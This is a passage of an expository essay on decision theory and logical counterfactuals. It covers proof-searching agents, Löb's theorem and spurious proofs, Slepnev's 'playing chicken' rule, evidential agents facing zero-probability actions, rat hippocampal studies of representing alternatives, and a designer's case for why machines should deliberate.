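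Another reader asked why the agent can't follow this argument itself, conclude that it will return 1, and so prove that it will not return 2. The argument assumes that the formal system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't use the argument to rule out finding a better payoff for action 2. A step-by-step trace of its own search would rule this out, but that proof would be too long for the search to include.

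This gives one answer to Salamon's puzzle about which beliefs an agent should keep when it supposes that it takes a2. The agent can keep everything it can prove, because none of it rules out a2. Determinism is still true, and the agent knows its own code perfectly, but while it deliberates it cannot reach the proof that it will take a1.

The method works only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using it to advise another program, whose options High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and whose code just returns Low. The adviser can easily prove that the program does not return Med, and therefore that *if* it returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the adviser happens to check Med before High, it will recommend Med. Soares and Fallenstein cite Benson-Tilsen (2014) to explain why the agent avoids this mistake when reasoning about itself. If it could prove that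 it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action led to the best payoff, and acting on that second proof could make its proof system wrong.

### Five dollars or ten

This protection depends on the agent checking every proof up to the limit before it acts. An agent that acts on the first comparison it proves can go badly wrong, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program returns 5 if the agent takes the 5 and 10 if it takes the 10. The agent searches for a proof of some statement of this form, with x larger than y:

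"If the agent takes the 5, the world returns x, and if the agent takes the 10, the world returns y."

If the agent finds such a proof, it takes the 5. If the search ends without one, it takes the 10. An agent that searches for long enough always finds one and takes the 5, even though one would expect the search to fail because ten is more than five.

The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". According to the part we need,

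if the system proves □P → P, then it also proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this only for statements it can already prove, even though it seems safe to assume for any P. The theorem applies only if the system can *prove* □P → P. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle that depends on misreading this condition as requiring only that □P → P be *true*. Because □P → P holds automatically when P has no proof, the misreading would imply that every statement without a proof is true, including "2 = 1".

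Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent takes the 10, the world returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search will find a proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the 5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half has a false "if" clause and is also true.
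4. So if P is provable, P is true. The first three steps use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them itself. It therefore proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid and P is true, but the second half of P is true only because the agent takes the 5, which it does because it has proved P. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent still finds the proof.

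Slepnev's original agent would take the 10 here. It would have a short proof that taking the 10 yields 10, and proving a second payoff for the same action would lead to the contradiction described above. But the agent needs a limit on the length of its proofs, and the world program doesn't determine what that limit should be. Without a limit, the agent would have to stop at some proof, and it might reach a spurious one first.

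Demski and Garrabrant's agent is also lopsided, because finding a proof can only make it take the 5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions yield and take the action with the higher proven payoff. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10, since the non-spurious proof takes only a line or two. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to analyse. If we replaced the world with a convoluted but equivalent program, the agent might find a spurious proof first.

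An agent that accepts proofs from others is even more exposed to spurious proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof about which action is best, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. A malicious program can give this agent a spurious proof that passes the check because it contains no mistakes.

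### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, repairs the agent with a rule that makes spurious proofs impossible. (UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.) The repair uses a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program will eventually stop. No computer can do this for every program. With such a device the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, by asking whether a program that searches for one would ever stop. The agent then follows three steps:

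1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe." If the man at the edge of the cliff followed it and proved that he would not jump, he would jump. But then he would have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system. So if his system is sound, he never finds such a proof, and this step never makes him jump.

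Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

*Lemma 1.* The system proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000. Both facts follow from the code of the world, as before.

*Lemma 2.* If the system is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved that action 1 yields 42. Using Lemma 1, it would then prove that the agent does not take action 1. The agent would then take action 1 by the first step of its program, so the system would have proved something false.

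So the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. Here the formal system must be sound, not just consistent. The agent consults an oracle that the system cannot simulate, so the system may be unable to prove what the agent does. A consistent system could then prove the false statement that the agent does not take action 1.

The same rule removes the spurious proof about the two bills. If P were provable, the system would prove that taking the 10 yields both 0 and 10, and would conclude that the agent does not take it. Under the rule, the agent would then take the 10 and get 10, which makes P false. Step 1 of the Löb argument therefore no longer holds, and the system cannot derive □P → P.

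The rule also gives "could" an exact meaning. The agent could take an action if its formal system does not prove that it won't. This is stricter than requiring that the agent has not yet made up its mind, because no further proof would rule the action out. As one commenter on the post observed, the rule also means the system must have a consistent account of what follows from every action, including those the agent never takes.

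The third label is harder to justify, because the agent has no recommendation when some action lacks a provable payoff. Slepnev expected this to happen often in games where the players have different payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent may lack proofs if the world involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

Later researchers restated these agents in *provability logic*, which treats □ as a basic symbol with its own rules and lets one calculate what such agents do without writing out their proofs. In this setting the agent no longer needs an explicit rule about playing chicken. It can go through the payoffs from best to worst, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does. If the system proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action led to the best payoff. If the system is sound, the agent would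 not take that action, so it would take another that it had proved leads to the best payoff, and would lose nothing. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length also makes the oracle unnecessary.

### True statements that give bad advice

Even when the agent chooses well, its theorems may not describe what *would* have happened had it chosen differently. In a comment on Slepnev's first post, a reader considers an agent that proves "if I return 1, the world returns 5" and "if I return 2, the world returns 1,000". It returns 2 and gets 1,000, so the second theorem is informative. But the first theorem has a false "if" clause, so its truth alone doesn't show that the agent would have got 5 by returning 1.

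The reader then replaces the proof search with a function that assigns each statement a probability. This would be more practical, since people can rarely prove what their actions will cause. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the function assigns 99% probability to each of the two statements in the middle column.

| Action | Statement with 99% probability | What the world's code returns for that action |
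|---|---|---|
| 1 | "If I return 1, the world returns 1" | 1,000 |
| 2 | "If I return 2, the world returns 5" | 5 |

The agent expects about 1 from the first action and about 5 from the second, so it returns 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its "if" clause is false and the second because the world does return 5. Scoring the function by how often it gave high probability to false statements would reveal no fault, although the agent lost 995 by relying on it.

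Slepnev replied that the difference between truth and provability seems to be at the heart of decision theory. A misleading statement about an untaken action can harm the proof-searching agent only if it is provable, and the agent's design prevents this in simple cases. Nobody has an equally clear test for which *probable* statements an agent may use.

Provability is not always enough either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10. But Peano arithmetic can prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

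1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10.
2. It can also confirm that this proof exists, and hence that the agent takes action 1. So it proves that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff is 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

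The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. The rule about playing chicken doesn't help, because Peano arithmetic never proves that the agent won't take action 1. Such a proof would also show that there is something Peano arithmetic cannot prove, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The proof is a poor guide to action because it reasons backwards, from the assumption that this agent takes action 1 to what must have been true for it to do so, which is that arithmetic was broken. The reasoning about the woman who was afraid of heights went wrong in the same way. A proof search has no step like the cut in Pearl's surgery.

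### Actions with no probability

Agents that learn from experience use probabilities instead of proofs, and for them the puzzle takes the form of the division by zero in Jeffrey's formula. One solution is to consider only reasoners who give every possible decision a positive probability, as *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) does. It argues that this is realistic, since even someone who has carefully inspected a decision-maker's program can't be sure that it won't change slightly before it runs.

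Demski and Garrabrant reply that a small probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose a robot is nearly certain that it will take the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged robot would probably do other disastrous things too. Given that it goes right, the robot should therefore expect disaster, however good the right-hand path is. If this is its only reason for always going left, it has made a mistake.

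Another idea is to have the agent try each action at random now and then, so that it learns what the action leads to when its circuits are working. The agent must not be able to predict these experiments, or it may treat them as special cases and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even unpredictable experiments can mislead it. Suppose someone applying for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her intentions. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but she wouldn't get the job if she were the kind of person who stole as a matter of course.

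The more recent *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an agent that is still learning and one that has become certain. It describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of their hypotheses is about a whole "universe" that contains the agent, and they choose as evidential decision theory recommends, treating their own action as evidence about which universe they are in. While they learn, they must have a *grain of uncertainty*, which means giving positive probability to every possible history and action. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

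Such an agent can learn what to expect from an action it has never taken. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a credence of 0.1 that the other is a copy and 0.9 that it is an unrelated player, and at first both defect. Copies always make the same move, while an unrelated pair would probably have differed by now, so every matching round raises their credence that they are copies. In this model, cooperating is better once that credence passes one half. If the share of unrelated players who would have defected in every round so far halves each round, it falls to 1/16 after four rounds. The odds that the two are copies are then 0.1 to 0.9 × 1/16, or 16 to 9, and both cooperate from then on. If the share never fell below 1/9, they would defect for ever.

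Once both agents have cooperated for long enough, their credence in defecting approaches zero. To say what would follow from defecting in the limit, Meulemans and colleagues use a *conditional completion*. They take a series of models that each give defection a positive probability ε, calculate what each model predicts given defection, and find the limit of these predictions as ε approaches zero. The table shows two such series.

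| What happens with probability ε (otherwise both cooperate) | Probability that the other defects if she does | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | ε / ε = 1 | 1 |
| Only she defects | 0 / ε = 0 | 3 |

Meulemans and colleagues use the first series, in which cooperating is worth 2, to explain why copies cooperate. The second series ends at the same point, with both players certain to cooperate, but makes defecting better. So the method replaces 0 / 0 with a definite number that depends on the choice of series. For agents with a common understanding of how they are related, Meulemans and colleagues add a probability distribution over the possible relationships between the agents. The agent uses this distribution for any action to which it gives zero probability. The proof-searching agent was supposed to get that information from the code of the world.

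Experience doesn't correct a bad choice of series, because the agent never takes the action in question. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed, non-random rules the agents might follow, there are beliefs that make those rules look best and that no observation will contradict. For example, an agent may be convinced, like the tribe with its sunrise ritual, that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic. The agent that takes the $5 also never tests its belief about the action it rejected, although it reached that belief by proof.

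Evidential reasoning can make the trap worse. An agent may accept that leaving its routine would *cause* no harm and still treat leaving as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The usual remedy is to explore more actively, for example by picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its credence and acting for a while as if it were true. For agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment, this can guarantee that they eventually act optimally in any environment they consider possible. But such an agent may cripple itself while exploring, and the guarantee still holds, because every action is optimal once the agent can no longer affect anything.

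## Which systems use the labels and what they gain

The agents that search for proofs compare actions because someone wrote them to. Salamon contrasts systems of this kind with rivers and thermostats, which change the world without comparing anything, but some readers of her posts doubted that she could make this distinction. One pointed out that a planet also has places it "could" go if other bodies had different positions and masses, and that it always follows the path determined by the laws of motion. Similarly, someone who knew the laws of physics could list everything a pebble might do, assign a value of 1 to whatever the laws require and 0 to the rest, and observe that the pebble always takes the best option. If that is enough to count as running a could/would/should algorithm, then everything runs one, and it makes no sense to ask why anyone would build a machine that does.

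Physics doesn't support the objection, even though physicists often calculate a path by finding the one that makes some quantity as small as possible. They can write the same orbit as the minimum or maximum of many different quantities, and nothing about the planet makes one of these its preference. We could just as well suppose that the planet wants something it has no means of getting, such as to become a whale, because its motion would look exactly the same.

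### Looking inside the system

A better reply is that a system uses the labels only if it physically contains representations of the alternatives and their values. The pebble's list exists only in the mind of the person describing it, while a chess computer has positions and scores in its memory.

We could read any list off the atoms in a pebble only by using a codebook that already contained the list and grew with every entry we added. We can also test a supposed representation by changing it. If we raise the score a chess program has stored for a knight move above all the others, the program moves the knight, but a pebble has no such score to raise.

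| System | What it stores | Does it compare actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | the temperature we set | No. It has no estimate of how warm the room would get with the heating on or off. |
| Chess program that searches | the position each move leads to, with a score | Yes. |
| Chess program that goes straight from position to move | rules such as "if the bishop is here and the centre is closed, move the knight there" | No. |

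The last program is a hard case because it might play as well as the program that searches. Its rules would then have to compress the results of an enormous number of games or searches. Something still compared moves, but before the game and perhaps in another machine. The reader who raised the pebble objection suspects that people are mostly like this, using rules of thumb left over from what worked for their ancestors.

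A program with simple input and output may still make predictions internally. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in a complex environment must in effect have an accurate predictive model of it. A large neural network trained only to output moves may therefore have learned what the moves lead to. Such a model isn't a list of moves with a score for each, so the proof doesn't show that every competent system is a could/would/should algorithm. But Adlam and colleagues accept that, in ordinary physical systems, the difference is a matter of degree.

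### One copy of the world for each action

Adlam and colleagues also describe what a system must physically do to deliberate. It needs a model of the world that includes itself. It makes a copy of the model for each action, represents itself as taking that action in the copy, and works out what follows.

Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10, and the exercise is worth 5. She needs two copies for walking, one with rain and one without:

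0.8 × (−10 + 5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

She then does the same for the bus and takes it if the result is above −3.

Like Pearl's surgery, copying lets someone who is bound to take the bus represent herself walking without supposing that a law of physics breaks. But it doesn't determine what else should differ between the copies, such as the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem.

An ordinary computer copies data easily, but no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a fully quantum system could not deliberate. They prove that even if its surroundings supplied any number of copies, no quantum operation could reliably carry out whichever action had done better in the trials.

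### Two paths in a rat's brain

Rats can't tell us whether they compare alternatives, but we can record their brain activity. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. If a cell for the left arm of a maze fires while the rat is still in the central arm, the brain is representing a place other than the rat's current location.

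In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,756 hippocampal cells in 12 rats. Each rat ran up the central arm of a forked maze and had to choose the correct side without any signal. As the rats approached the fork, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm sometimes fired in strict alternation. The representation switched with each cycle of a brain rhythm, about every 125 milliseconds.

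This regular alternation appeared in 8–9% of the samples of cell pairs. Kay and colleagues also decoded the rat's represented position from all the recorded activity, and found 141 periods in which this position switched sides over at least four cycles in a row. Shuffling the order of the cycles rarely produced so much alternation (P = 0.0034), and 93 of the 141 periods were also significant when tested individually. Individual cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when a rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back. All of this often occurred while the rats were running, and didn't require them to stop and look around.

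These results fit "could" quite well, since the two arms are the rat's two options. They don't show "would" or "should". Kay and colleagues did not find a value attached to either arm, and the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat then took.

*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) later cast doubt even on "could". The team recorded from 16 rats looking for scattered food in an open box, with no fork to choose at. In each theta cycle, the position represented in the brain swept outwards from the rat, about 24° to one side of where its head was pointing, and usually to the other side in the next cycle. The sweeps were strong in the entorhinal cortex and appeared about 20 milliseconds later in the hippocampus, which gets much of its input from there. They reached places the rats had never visited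 and could not get to, and they continued during dreaming sleep. Vollan and colleagues think the sweeps are a general way of sampling the surroundings.

*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) shows how such sweeps could look like a choice between two paths. Nakano and colleagues simulated a rat in a forked maze with a signal that swept left and right in straight lines, regardless of the walls. The usual decoding method can return only places the animal has visited, so it assigned the sweeps to the two arms. In recordings from a real rat in a similar maze, the alternation also occurred on the way back, when the rules allowed only one correct turn, and at corners with only one way to go.

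That is a serious problem for the view that the rat is weighing its options, though the recordings come from a single animal. Nakano and colleagues propose a maze shaped like an F, with both choice arms on the same side. If the activity still alternated between the two arms, a fixed habit of sweeping left and right could not explain it.

Other experiments come closer to finding values. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats crossing a honeycomb of platforms towards a goal they had to remember. At each step the rat waited on its platform until two neighbouring ones rose, and then picked one. The sweeps tended to point towards the goal, whichever way the rat was facing or moving, and more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes. Yu and colleagues measured those sweeps while the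 rat was waiting, before it knew which two platforms it would be offered, so the sweeps can't have been a comparison of the two. They see the sweeps as evidence of planning, but the sweeps look more like a record of where the rat wants to go.

Nakano and colleagues also mention Comrie, Monroe and colleagues (2024), who found in *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* that the places represented in the hippocampus changed with the task's rules and rewards, and included distant places. A fixed left–right sweep would not easily produce these results. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, had already suggested that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, not just the animal's likely future.

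So rats represent places they are not in, and what they want seems to influence which ones. The evidence does not yet cover the last part of Salamon's definition, in which the result of the comparison triggers the action. Loren Frank, the senior researcher on the 2020 experiment, says in *Flexible minds*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2025), that "we currently don't understand how a hypothetical becomes a reality".

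### Choosing first and explaining afterwards

One of Salamon's readers thinks we shouldn't believe people who say they considered several options and took the best. The reader thinks people usually choose quickly on instinct and then bend their conscious reasoning to favour that choice. In some experiments, researchers can predict what a subject will do, and the subject afterwards gives a plausible but false explanation. The reader adds that many human reactions are too fast for the brain to have formed, evaluated and compared several possible responses.

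The point about false explanations seems right, so we can't establish that someone ran a could/would/should algorithm just by asking. But it doesn't show that nobody ever runs one. Another reader describes going into the kitchen for dessert, remembering what is in the fridge and cupboards, and thinking about what would taste best and what needs eating up. The same person presumably doesn't do this before catching a falling cup. Salamon claims only that people have this structure approximately, and it would be enough for her purposes if they sometimes did.

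The point about speed is weaker than it looks, because representing alternatives need not be slow if a rat's brain can represent two paths within a quarter of a second. We don't know how long it takes to evaluate the alternatives.

### The designer's counterfactuals

Salamon asks whether a designer who wants her machine, Joe, to win as much as possible for her should build it to compare alternatives.

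Without any assumptions about Joe's world, the best design might be a jumble of wires that happens to have useful physical effects. Salamon therefore adds the *policy-equivalence assumption*: the world may be affected by Joe's actions and by what he would have done on receiving other inputs, but by nothing else about his insides. Two machines with the same policy then do equally well, however they work.

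This lets the designer put any computation she likes inside Joe without any loss, as long as his policy stays the same. She can even use the computation she would have used to work out what Joe should do. Joe then gets his counterfactuals from her, so his question "what would happen if I followed policy X?" has the same answer as her question "what would happen if I built a machine that followed policy X?"

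Joe may act differently from how she would act in his place. Suppose she is a causal decision theorist and builds Joe before a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor will ask Joe for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor will give him $10,000, but only if he would have paid on tails. A Joe who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 to her on average, and a Joe who refuses is worth nothing. She therefore builds one who pays, although she would keep her own $100 if she had already seen the coin land tails. For the same reason, she builds a Joe who takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has not yet examined him.

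Joe also inherits any flaws in his designer's counterfactuals. Suppose the predictor studied the designer and filled the box last week, and she starts building Joe today. As a causal decision theorist, she treats the contents as fixed, so she builds him to take both boxes. A designer who thinks her choice also determines what others running her algorithm do would build him to take only one. This doesn't explain where the designer's own counterfactuals come from, but Salamon thinks we can learn something by asking which kinds of agents would build which others.

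### Advice and design

An adviser and a designer judge decisions differently. An adviser takes the agent's current beliefs and options as given and recommends the best option. A designer judges a whole decision procedure by how well it does on average in a given situation. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, when both boxes are full, the adviser tells the agent to take both, while the designer prefers a procedure that leaves the $1,000 behind.

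The designer can also check whether a procedure fits the problem. In the smoking lesion problem, if everyone in the town enjoyed smoking and followed causal decision theory, they would all smoke. A smoker's chance of having the lesion would then be 20%, not the stated 80%, so we can't put these people into the problem as described. It would be unfair to give a procedure false beliefs about itself and then criticize it for the result.

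Lewis would have resisted this, since he wanted decision theory to advise people who are a little irrational, at least about themselves. Real agents often misjudge their own habits, so a designer can't just assume that their beliefs will fit. The designer also needs a set of probabilities from before the agent has observed anything, which the adviser does without. These are easy to state for a coin toss, but it is much less clear which mathematical truths, for example, they should already include.

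I think the designer's view is more useful than the adviser's for explaining what the labels are good for. An adviser speaks to someone who is already deliberating, but a designer can compare that person with a machine that never deliberates.

### A table with a quadrillion rows

Policy equivalence shows only that deliberation does no harm. A designer with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy in advance and store it in Joe as a table, and Joe would do just as well. Salamon thinks we have to consider limits on computation to see why Joe should deliberate.

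Suppose Joe receives 50 yes-or-no observations before he acts. A complete table needs a row for every combination, or 2⁵⁰ rows (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵). A designer who worked out one row every microsecond would need about 36 years to fill it in. If Joe deliberates instead, he works out only the row for the case he is in. Even if he met a new case every second for the same 36 years, he would work out only about a millionth of the table. A chess program saves effort in the same way. Once its opponent has moved, it can ignore the positions that other moves would have led to.

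The designer could fill in some rows and have Joe guess the rest from similar cases. This goes wrong when features of the situation interact, as Adlam and colleagues point out. For example, a machine that had learned that each of two medicines was safe might guess that they were safe together. Joe would also need a new table if his goals changed, whereas a Joe who deliberates could keep his predictions and change only the values.

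But a table is easy to improve on. A short program can sort a list of names without storing the answer for every possible list or comparing the expected payoffs of different swaps, because someone has already found the regularity in the problem. The thermostat is a good design for the same reason. Deliberation is useful when the cases are too varied for the designer to find such a rule, and when working out a single case takes little enough computation for Joe to do it on the spot.

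The whole argument also depends on policy equivalence, which can fail. A chess program can lose on time because it takes too long to find the best move. Someone might also reward machines for containing a table, regardless of what they do with it. Salamon also assumes that Joe picks from a finite list of policies, but this fails when two agents can each respond to the other's whole policy. If Joe's opponent has three policies, Joe has 2³ = 8 ways of assigning "cooperate" or "defect" to them. If the opponent can respond to Joe in the same way, it needs 2⁸ = 256 policies. No pair of finite numbers works, because each agent would need more policies than the other.

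Salamon gives heat as her example of a failure. Every physical computation gives off heat, which normally matters far less than what the machine does. She suggests that this could change in a distant future where most matter was organised for computing and ran close to the limits of physical efficiency. If the heat from Joe's thinking mattered as much as his choices, his designer might do better with the jumble of wires.
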